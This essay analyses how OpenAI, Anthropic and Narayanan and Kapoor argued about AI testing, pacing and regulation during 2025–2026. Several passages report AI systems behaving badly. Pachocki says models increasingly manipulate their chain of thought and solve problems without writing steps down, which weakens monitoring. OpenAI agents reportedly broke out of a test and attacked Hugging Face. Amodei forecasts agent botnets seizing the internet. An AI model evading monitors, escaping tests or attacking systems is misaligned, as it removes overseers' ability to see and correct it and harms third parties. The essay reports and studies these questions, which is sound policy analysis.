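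Altman also gives evidence against quick adaptation. He cites social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling. When a senator asked at the May hearing whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, he answered, "I would say not particularly." By then, companies had been running such feeds for more than a decade.

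In the essay, Altman advises developers to solve alignment first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". This advice would be much the same if progress were jagged, or if AI didn't speed up AI research. It would look reckless without the claim about adaptation, because Altman expects that "some things will go really wrong" and relies on society to learn from them.

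The advice therefore depends on adaptation. Adaptation works only when harm is recoverable, and the feedback loops leave less time for it. The requirement to solve alignment first is meant to guard against the worst mistakes, but the two steps don't specify how anyone would know that alignment had been solved, or who would hold back the second step until then.

### Tests without a veto

A year later, on 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a detailed proposal for Congress, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the law would require developers to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the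 model without penalty. Large developers would also have to undergo annual independent audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

Altman took a similar message to Washington that week. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports, citing people familiar with the message, that he urged Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and reject proposals for federal sign-off. The article presents this as a case for keeping government review voluntary. OpenAI's own document goes further and would eventually make the tests compulsory, leaving only the release decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, highlights the same limit on the evaluator's power in its commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

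OpenAI's proposal would help the government detect and understand a danger, but would leave the decision and the intervention largely to the company. Publishing the findings would put pressure on a developer that ignored them. But a developer in a close race might still release the model, and then a successful test would not have produced a timely warning in the sense that matters (q).

The document gives more weight to feedback than Altman's essay did. OpenAI reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, predicts that it will increase competitive pressure, and admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. It asks CAISI to develop indicators as an urgent priority and wants outside assessors to check developers' measurements. The proposal therefore arranges for someone to watch for warning signs from a feedback loop, which is necessary if those signs are to be noticed.

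In 2025 Altman saw no need for NIST to set AI standards, but OpenAI now wanted to expand a centre inside NIST. Its stated reason was new AI abilities relevant to cyberattacks, biological misuse and autonomous action. In the same week, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing. OpenAI and the White House still disagreed about who should run the evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that the order put the National Security Agency in charge, while OpenAI preferred civilian scientists.

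A third explanation is commercial. California, New York and Illinois had developed their own frontier AI laws, and a single federal law would spare OpenAI from complying with many different ones. In July, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned of "policy creep" and a "patchwork of state laws" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that confusion among the states would harm safety as well as business, which could be true even if OpenAI also stood to save money.

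### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay with a much darker tone than Altman's. Pachocki (2026) starts from the same trend, writing that AI has kept getting more intelligent over several years as developers train it on larger computers. Based on internal results, he has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

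Pachocki then discusses surprise, which Altman's 2025 testimony left out. He says that large training runs are experiments, "and we are sometimes surprised by their results", and that these results become harder to interpret as models improve. This is compatible with precise scaling laws, because a developer can forecast a model's general level of ability without knowing how it will behave. He also says that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. A smooth curve of test scores may therefore be a poor guide to abilities that tests measure badly.

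Pachocki's main reason for caution is that OpenAI's method of monitoring reasoning models is becoming less reliable. These models work through problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, which OpenAI reads for signs of misbehaviour. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing what a model writes there, so that it has no direct incentive to hide its intentions. Pachocki reports that this reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise. He says models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any steps down.

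In the earlier model, weaker monitoring lowers q. This is a particular problem for the feedback framing, because faster self-improvement is less frightening if someone can see it going wrong. If the developer's main monitoring tool fails while the self-improvement loop speeds up, the developer will notice problems later and have less time to respond before they get worse.

Pachocki concludes that no lab can responsibly go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. He also wants the companies' own safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

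Pachocki is not asking developers to stop. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI, but he warns that this argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) calls the reasoning circular. It isn't strictly circular, since defenders may need capable models if somebody else is going to build dangerous ones anyway. But every developer can use the argument, and it sets no limit on speed.

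The same difficulty appears in his account of OpenAI's research. He says the company works towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that greatly accelerating research is the right choice for the field. If every laboratory reasons like this, all of them speed up even though each would prefer a slower race. That is a good reason to ask for coordination and to doubt that voluntary slowdowns would last without it.

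OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration the same day. Kahn reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. This ratio measures effort, although Kahn describes it as research output, and an agent's workday may produce less than a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed human help. Kahn also reports that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

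### From an essay to a policy

Three days later, OpenAI turned Pachocki's concerns into policy requests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, and asked governments for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessment, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, but Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities".

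Lehane was more guarded than his colleagues about recursive self-improvement, partly because he used a narrower definition. In June OpenAI had defined it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", and by that definition it had plainly begun. In September Lehane said that the fully autonomous form, in which AI systems drive each new generation themselves, "is not happening today". He cited agents that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work, but called this only evidence of where AI development is heading. A law that required a slowdown when recursive self-improvement begins could therefore apply immediately or not for years, depending on which of OpenAI's definitions it used.

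OpenAI made further commitments in the middle of the month. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "most supportive" of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman had given his "disastrous" answer 16 months earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports mandatory independent audits, a return to the third step of Altman's 2023 plan. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said on 15 September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

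New evidence explains the move from June to September better than a change of government, since the Trump administration was in office throughout. In those months OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, and its monitoring weakened. Its agents also broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some training. These events also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible. The timing of the essay may also have had a narrower cause. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings after a leak about the model's design because he feared that other developers would stop protecting their ability to monitor.

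OpenAI could also have a competitive reason for its new position, since a company that wants to slow down loses less if its rivals have to slow down too. Lehane proposed that the federal rules apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. This would exempt small competitors, which weakens the charge that OpenAI wanted to keep them out.

The contrast in tone is partly due to who was speaking. Pachocki was writing about research problems, and Lehane's job is to win support for policies that can pass. In early September, just before Pachocki's essay appeared, Altman told Axios to expect "much, much, much more capable models". He also said he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony. He blamed its failure to do so on the difficulty of regulating fast-moving technology, and didn't mention his own warnings against approval rules. But within two weeks all three men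 had publicly accepted slower development.

They had not settled who could enforce it. Pachocki wanted outside bodies to enforce conditions for continued development. Lehane still offered the June proposal, under which the government's evaluators could not block a release, as the path to a federal law.

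## Anthropic: one exponential, three successive policies

Anthropic has also changed its position on who should restrain AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has told policymakers since 2023 that AI improves exponentially and that they should plan for where that growth leads. He has used this claim to argue first for transparency laws, then for compulsory tests backed by a government power to block a model, and then for slowing the whole industry. He explains the move from transparency laws to compulsory tests by saying that, early on, he thought the direction of AI progress was clear but the form of its dangers was not.

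### A dated forecast

Amodei testified in July 2023 to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman ten weeks earlier. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, called AI progress "predictable" and listed what drives it. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over the two to three years that he asked senators to plan for. The rates imply large growth in what goes into a model, though within a very wide range, and they don't measure what the model can do.

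Amodei needed other evidence to forecast a particular danger. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could supply the steps in a biological attack that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this to a "substantial risk" that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

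That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In June 2026, Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that had already appeared, so by his own account the danger had not clearly arrived. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about what models could do without safeguards, not whether anyone would carry out an attack, and Anthropic had already begun to add safeguards. A fair test would measure how much a model without safeguards helps someone who lacks expert training, and Amodei cited no such test in June. He was less accurate about the order of the dangers, since he ranked biology above cybersecurity in 2023 but first found the risk undeniable in cybersecurity.

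His 2023 recommendations were already strict. He wanted Congress to require every new model to pass safety tests before release, with further checks at intervals during training. He accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which "may be a necessary outcome". He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy and it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without releasing it widely. He therefore asked for funding for research on measurement, with NIST in charge.

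### Direction and form

Three years later, Amodei recounted the history of his views in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but left out this early request. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might itself misbehave on a disastrous scale, but not exactly how these risks would appear, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore concluded that developers should disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and that legislators could later use that evidence to write more precise laws. In 2025 it supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53.

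His evidence that detailed rules can miss their target comes from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, it will probably devote 95% of its compliance work to unimportant ones and find that the list omits some of the biggest risks. The figure is illustrative, but the experience is relevant, and Anthropic could revise its policy far more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

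In the earlier model, uncertainty about the form the danger will take lowers e, the share of the danger that a rule removes, and transparency raises q, the chance of timely warning. Amodei then argues that the form has become visible. Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, so legislators now have a better idea of what a test should look for. If e rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while q stays at 0.5, the earlier example favours acting early instead of waiting, even though the danger is no more likely. Someone who expects the same exponential throughout can therefore support, in good faith, a weak law in 2025 and a strong one in 2026.

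He compares the law he now wants to the rules for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of them. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

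The argument is convincing for cyber risk but weaker for the rest of the proposal. Regulators learned little from Mythos Preview about what a biological or loss-of-control emergency would look like, yet the proposal would require tests for those too. If a general idea of the danger is enough to justify compulsory tests for biological weapons in 2026, it is not clear why it wasn't enough in 2024, especially since Amodei had asked for such tests in 2023. Better testing methods could explain the change, but he does not make that case in the essay.

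He also gives a political reason for the earlier restraint. Most policymakers saw AI as something like a new consumer app, and transparency measures "felt like all that was possible". Either reason would have led Anthropic to the same policy, so we cannot tell from its choice in 2025 which mattered more.

Waiting for the form to become clear could also take too long if the trend continues. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two, and says that Congress can take several years to act. By those estimates, a law that Congress began to write in June 2026 could arrive too late. He concedes that recent government action is at least a year behind, but still advises against going further before stronger measures are needed. He recommends laying the foundations for a quicker response.

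### From a curve to a loop

By September, Amodei (2026) was asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, he says, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to.

With the first reason, Amodei moves from the trend framing to the feedback framing. In June he extended a long-established curve. In September he argued that the process behind the curve had changed and could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He treats the incident as a warning sign. It did little damage, but he reasons that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could do far more. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group could take over the internet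 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is another forecast with a date, but he gives no calculation for it, and it depends on developers failing to correct the agents' behaviour as fast as the agents' abilities grow.

Anthropic had described the feedback loop in a June report, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, though the company said that AI could not yet build its successors without people. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since much of the code may be routine. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that recursive self-improvement in software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Amodei's September argument depends only on AI's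 abilities growing faster than the work of making them safe.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices while it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
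- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei also explains why he wants to slow down in 2026 when he did not join the calls for a pause in 2023. He writes that a pause "made little sense" then because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

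This is a good argument for saving a limited delay for later. If companies and governments will tolerate only a year of slower progress, alignment researchers would learn more from it in 2026 than in 2023. But it doesn't show that an earlier delay would have had no value, because alignment research is not the only use of time. Amodei had said in his testimony that the science of testing was immature and that AI companies needed stronger security. Researchers could have worked on both in 2023, and legislators could have used the time to write laws. The September essay itself lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

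### Cosmic dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that AI risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small". He rejects the view, which he says people already held when he entered the field, that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

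The first part of this is correct and useful. The probability of disaster depends on what people do as well as on the technology, so a single figure is incomplete without an assumption about their behavior. But better choices can still leave the risk too high, just as a driver who slows down on ice may still be too likely to crash on some roads. The disagreement over Amodei's policy is about how far and how quickly careful practice can reduce the risk.

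In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this point without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example of safe practice. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group considers an international agreement probably necessary.

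Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In June the company had sounded more open to a pause. A passage quoted by the Internet Governance Project shows that Anthropic thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. But Fortune reports that it supported an actual pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same conditions. The two positions are compatible if Amodei now thinks nobody will meet those conditions, though that would not make a pause undesirable.

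The case against stopping alone is easier to make. RogerDearnaley made it with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that shared the essay. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads the race and a 60% chance when a less careful company does, Anthropic would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%, by leaving. This assumes that Anthropic's presence does not speed up the others, but Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the race would be slower without Anthropic, the chance of AI going well after it left could be higher than 60%, which would weaken the case for staying.

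### What a six-week delay buys

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

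The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Lifland says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned to recover most of the lost time.

Anthropic also adopted a second measure, as an experiment, which could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei proposes that the law should require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI from building its successors without people. Lifland gives median estimates for all three measures:

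| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The waiting period has more effect than the pretraining delay, which happens once, because each new model has to wait before it can help build the next. This repeated wait slows the feedback loop. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait come from very wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has its own reasons to describe the delay as minor.

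Counting the days lost also ignores Amodei's stated purpose for the delay. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay will have reduced risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. The estimate shows only that the delay does little toward the aim of his September essay, which was to slow AI progress.

### The leaked bill

Six weeks before this announcement, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House of Representatives in July.

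Under the leaked bill, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. The evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they assessed could pay them.

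Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that these evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaping models and automated research.

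Two features of the draft fit badly with Amodei's arguments. In June he had warned that fixed requirements miss unexpected risks and that laws are hard to change. Those warnings support letting an agency update the standards as the form of the danger becomes clearer, but Hashim reports that the draft never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The requirement that a risk be foreseeable and imminent is also hard to reconcile with rapid self-improvement, because officials may have little time left to prevent a disaster once they can prove in court that it is imminent.

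Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that the draft turned the June proposals into legal language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. He defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left state regulation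 untouched.

Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards. Mowshowitz has the stronger position if the harm could be irreversible. But Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary power, because the government had forced it to withdraw its two newest models in June. Hashim thinks this experience explains the draft, which he reads as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration.

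Amodei's November principles are closer to his June essay than to the draft:

| | June essay | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that certify themselves | Government agencies, or private bodies that they license |
| Who can block a model | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
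| What happens to state laws | Not discussed | Federal law overrides several kinds | States can go further in most areas |

The November version also extends the blocking power to training and internal use. No new discovery about AI risk between October and November explains these differences. The draft may have been an opening offer to a reluctant Congress, and the backlash may have persuaded Anthropic to ask for more. The political outlook had also changed. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and demands for new restrictions were growing.

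### Marketing, capture and costly actions

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic profits from alarm. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk the company's marketing department and says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the leader from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that a company that is winning the race, and was then preparing to go public, should not decide how fast everyone develops AI.

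These are separate charges. The marketing charge is that warnings about AI's power advertise Anthropic's products. The main evidence is timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June report on self-improvement came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to go public. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says the June essay came out the same week as Claude Fable 5. The November essay followed less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. But Anthropic released products and dealt with investors throughout 2026, so almost any essay would have appeared close to some commercial event. Amodei had also made his main warning in 2023, long before the share sale. A warning that helps sales can still be accurate, and AISI, which sells no models, found the jump in cyber skill in its own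 tests.

Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The leaked draft gives this charge some support, because weak evaluators and a high bar for blocking would have suited every large developer, including Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* provides evidence against the idea that the large companies are writing the rules together. It describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on whether the charge is true, because it concerns who should have the power to set the pace, whatever their motives.

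Anthropic's defenders point to actions that harmed the company's own interests. Dawn (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then put it on a national security blacklist. That was a serious consequence, and the refusal suggests that the company will sometimes put its principles ahead of revenue. But the refusal is only indirect evidence about Amodei's forecasts, because someone could refuse such work without believing that AI threatens humanity.

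The pretraining delay is more relevant, but it is unclear how much it sets Anthropic back. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although a share price can move for many reasons in one morning. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training run again if necessary. A second delay in January, with competitors already training their next models, would set Anthropic back more and would be better evidence that he means what he says about pacing.

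## AI as normal technology: slow spread, unforeseeable effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from how people adopt new technologies, whereas Altman, Pachocki and Amodei start from what AI models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict models.

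Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will transform the economy slowly, over decades, but that nobody can foresee most of its effects on society. They combine a trend framing of the pace with a surprise framing of the effects. The title "AI as normal technology" can mislead people about the second claim. The introduction to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, presents AI as similar enough to past technologies "that we have a road map to deal with it", and a listener could easily conclude that AI's consequences are predictable.

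### From invention to diffusion

The essay separates four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads, which may require new workflows, habits and laws. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting many law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

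Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause sudden economic change. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between access and use in AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

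Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. With other researchers, they had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar cycle in hours.

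Narayanan and Kapoor use a sepsis detector to explain why people are slow to trust complex models with important decisions, but the example is less reassuring than they suggest. The software company Epic built the tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Caution had not kept the tool out of hospitals, which were already using it when outside researchers exposed the problem.

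### Against probabilities of catastrophe

Many people who worry about AI estimate the chance of a catastrophe, multiply it by the harm and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not make policy this way. They say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model of the process, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Each policy's costs and benefits are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce the danger might increase it.

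"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring AI developers to hold a licence restricts freedom in a way that funding cyberdefence does not, so it needs a stronger justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and better measurements settled whether it would hit. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can show how a future crisis will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system pursues goals nobody intended, as speculative, like the asteroid risk.

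The objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a government still has to judge how likely the danger is. In the earlier decision model with an even chance of timely warning, rejecting a fully effective safety rule makes sense only if the danger has less than about a 1% chance of being real. A government that rejects the rule without naming a probability is still acting as if the danger is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own forecast as the median outcome, which is a rough claim about probability. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Astronomers could dismiss the threat from the asteroid YR4 only after they had measured its path, and nobody has comparable measurements for misalignment.

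The alternative proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This works well when such policies are enough to contain the danger. If they are not, policymakers still have to decide whether the remaining risk justifies a restriction.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning the publication of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be hard to enforce, since many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also think it would make society more fragile. If most products depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all, just as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running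 Microsoft Windows.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors stopping harm close to where it occurs. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch a suspicious message whoever wrote it. A laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not the customer used AI.

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful under almost any view of AI. They include early warning systems, reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to fund research, because very little is known about how criminals use AI. A few of their proposals are riskier. Open release of models and competition among regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these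 measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* because readers often misunderstood their original essay. Its first section is headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They write that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if people use only the capabilities that already exist. These effects depend on how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Many observers expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say had not happened, but most did not expect "AI psychosis", in which chatbots that flatter and agree with users appear to feed their delusions.

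Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published predictions for the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the social effects wrong, which he conceded. His record fits their view, though one forecaster's record is weak evidence for a general rule.

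The two claims are compatible, because it is possible to predict how fast institutions will change without predicting what the changes will be. Someone can be confident that hospitals will take 20 years to reorganise around AI without knowing whether patients will be better off. Together, the claims also explain the policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The two argue that if governments cannot foresee AI's effects, they need to be able to react to whatever happens, and that slow diffusion gives them time to do so.

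The weak point in the argument from slow spread is that a harmful effect may not require wide or heavy use. Chatbots harmed some vulnerable users within a few years of their release, while most people, according to "AI as Normal Technology", were using them lightly. A slow average pace gives little protection against a harm that appears among the first users, or one that a single user can cause.

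### The 2026 restatement

Rishi Bommasani joined Narayanan and Kapoor to found a research organisation, STABL, which they announced on 10 November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as transformative but say that the pace of its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They say that institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people have detailed plans for building and aligning AI but seldom discuss how society will absorb it.

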